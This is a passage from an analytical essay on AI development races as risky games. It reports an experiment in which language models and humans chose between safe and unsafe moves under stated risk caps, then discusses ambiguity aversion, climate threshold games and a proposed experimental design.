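*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the same game against copies of themselves. Every prompt stated the cap, so this study doesn't test unknown risk either.

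Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and the human players 56 per cent. The next table shows how five of the seven models responded to the cap, with ten races per model at each cap level. It also gives the prediction of an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more.

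| Share of Unsafe choices | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The two GPT models barely responded to the risk, while the Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as it rose. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to switching outright, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of human choices, was a poor predictor of the model's.

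Pham and colleagues interpret the models' choices cautiously. They tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very tolerant of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured risk tolerance, by contrast, had almost no relation to their behaviour in the race. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of what people would do and even weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger it can't measure.

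### Attitudes to ambiguity

Many people avoid the ambiguous bets in Ellsberg's urns, but those bets offer a moderate chance of winning a prize, while AI developers face a chance of losing everything. Dannenberg and colleagues note that experiments typically find aversion to ambiguity, but they cite work by Di Mauro and Maffioletti (2004) in which people's response to ambiguity depended on the kind of outcome and how likely it was.

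| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People avoid ambiguity | People seek ambiguity |
| Loss | People seek ambiguity | People avoid ambiguity |

If this pattern holds in an AI race, developers who think disaster is unlikely should dislike ambiguity about it, whether they see disaster as an unlikely loss or survival as a likely gain. Those who think disaster is likely should prefer ambiguity and act on the more hopeful estimates. In the worked model, ambiguity about the baseline danger would then make the first group more careful and the second less careful. A small laboratory might also see winning as an unlikely gain, which would lead it to prefer ambiguity even if it thought disaster was unlikely.

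People are also more averse to ambiguity when somebody else has better information, which is why Dannenberg and colleagues made sure that even the experimenters didn't know how the balls were divided. Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, so developers may mind that ambiguity less than participants in standard urn experiments do. But they may mind it more if a rival has run tests and kept the results secret.

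Experiments in which people compete also give mixed results. People invested less in a contest when the prize was ambiguous, but bidders in first-price auctions behaved as if they liked ambiguity about their rivals. The experimental evidence is therefore not enough to show that modellers should assume developers are averse to ambiguity.

### From students to companies and states

Students in the ambiguous-threshold game earned €15.20 on average, and the prize in the AI race was £2. These sums are too small to show how people weigh extinction. The theory's predictions also depend on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe in the poker-chip game had cost each player €150 instead of €15, cooperation could have survived a range of possible thresholds up to about 158 chips wide, so the range from 100 to 200 would no longer have undone it. A developer that regards disaster as an enormous loss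 might therefore cooperate even when it is very uncertain about the threshold.

However, the climate games don't include a race. Their players contribute money at a cost that doesn't depend on what the others do, and they don't compete for a prize. In an AI race, a developer that takes more care makes its rival more likely to win. Contributions in the climate games also add up, so a player who gives more can make up for one who gives less. In most AI race models, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions or on those of the least careful developer. The climate games fit better when developers contribute to something shared, such as safety research they can all use.

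Companies and governments can also hire analysts to do calculations that confuse students, which should bring their behaviour closer to the theory. That may not be an improvement, because self-interested players would have bought no chips when the threshold was unknown, whereas the students bought 77 per group. A company board that answers to investors might contribute less than the students did.

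Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in real negotiations. At Copenhagen in 2009, countries agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts that were too small to do it. This is consistent with an unknown threshold, but ordinary free-riding on gradual warming would produce the same gap. The sharp change in behaviour near the predicted limit should hold up best outside the lab, because the theory specified it in advance and it is a difference between treatments, not the exact amount that students gave.

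A small change to the AI race game would give more direct evidence about ambiguity. Researchers could tell one set of pairs that the cap is 50 per cent, a second that it is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, and a third that it is either 10 or 90 per cent, without giving the odds. Players learn nothing about the cap until the race is over, so those who average the two possible caps would behave the same in the first two treatments. Any difference between the second and third would come from how players respond to not knowing the odds. If they followed maxmin, they would choose Unsafe less often in the third. To resemble a disaster that ruins everybody, the setback would also have to wipe out the loser's earnings.
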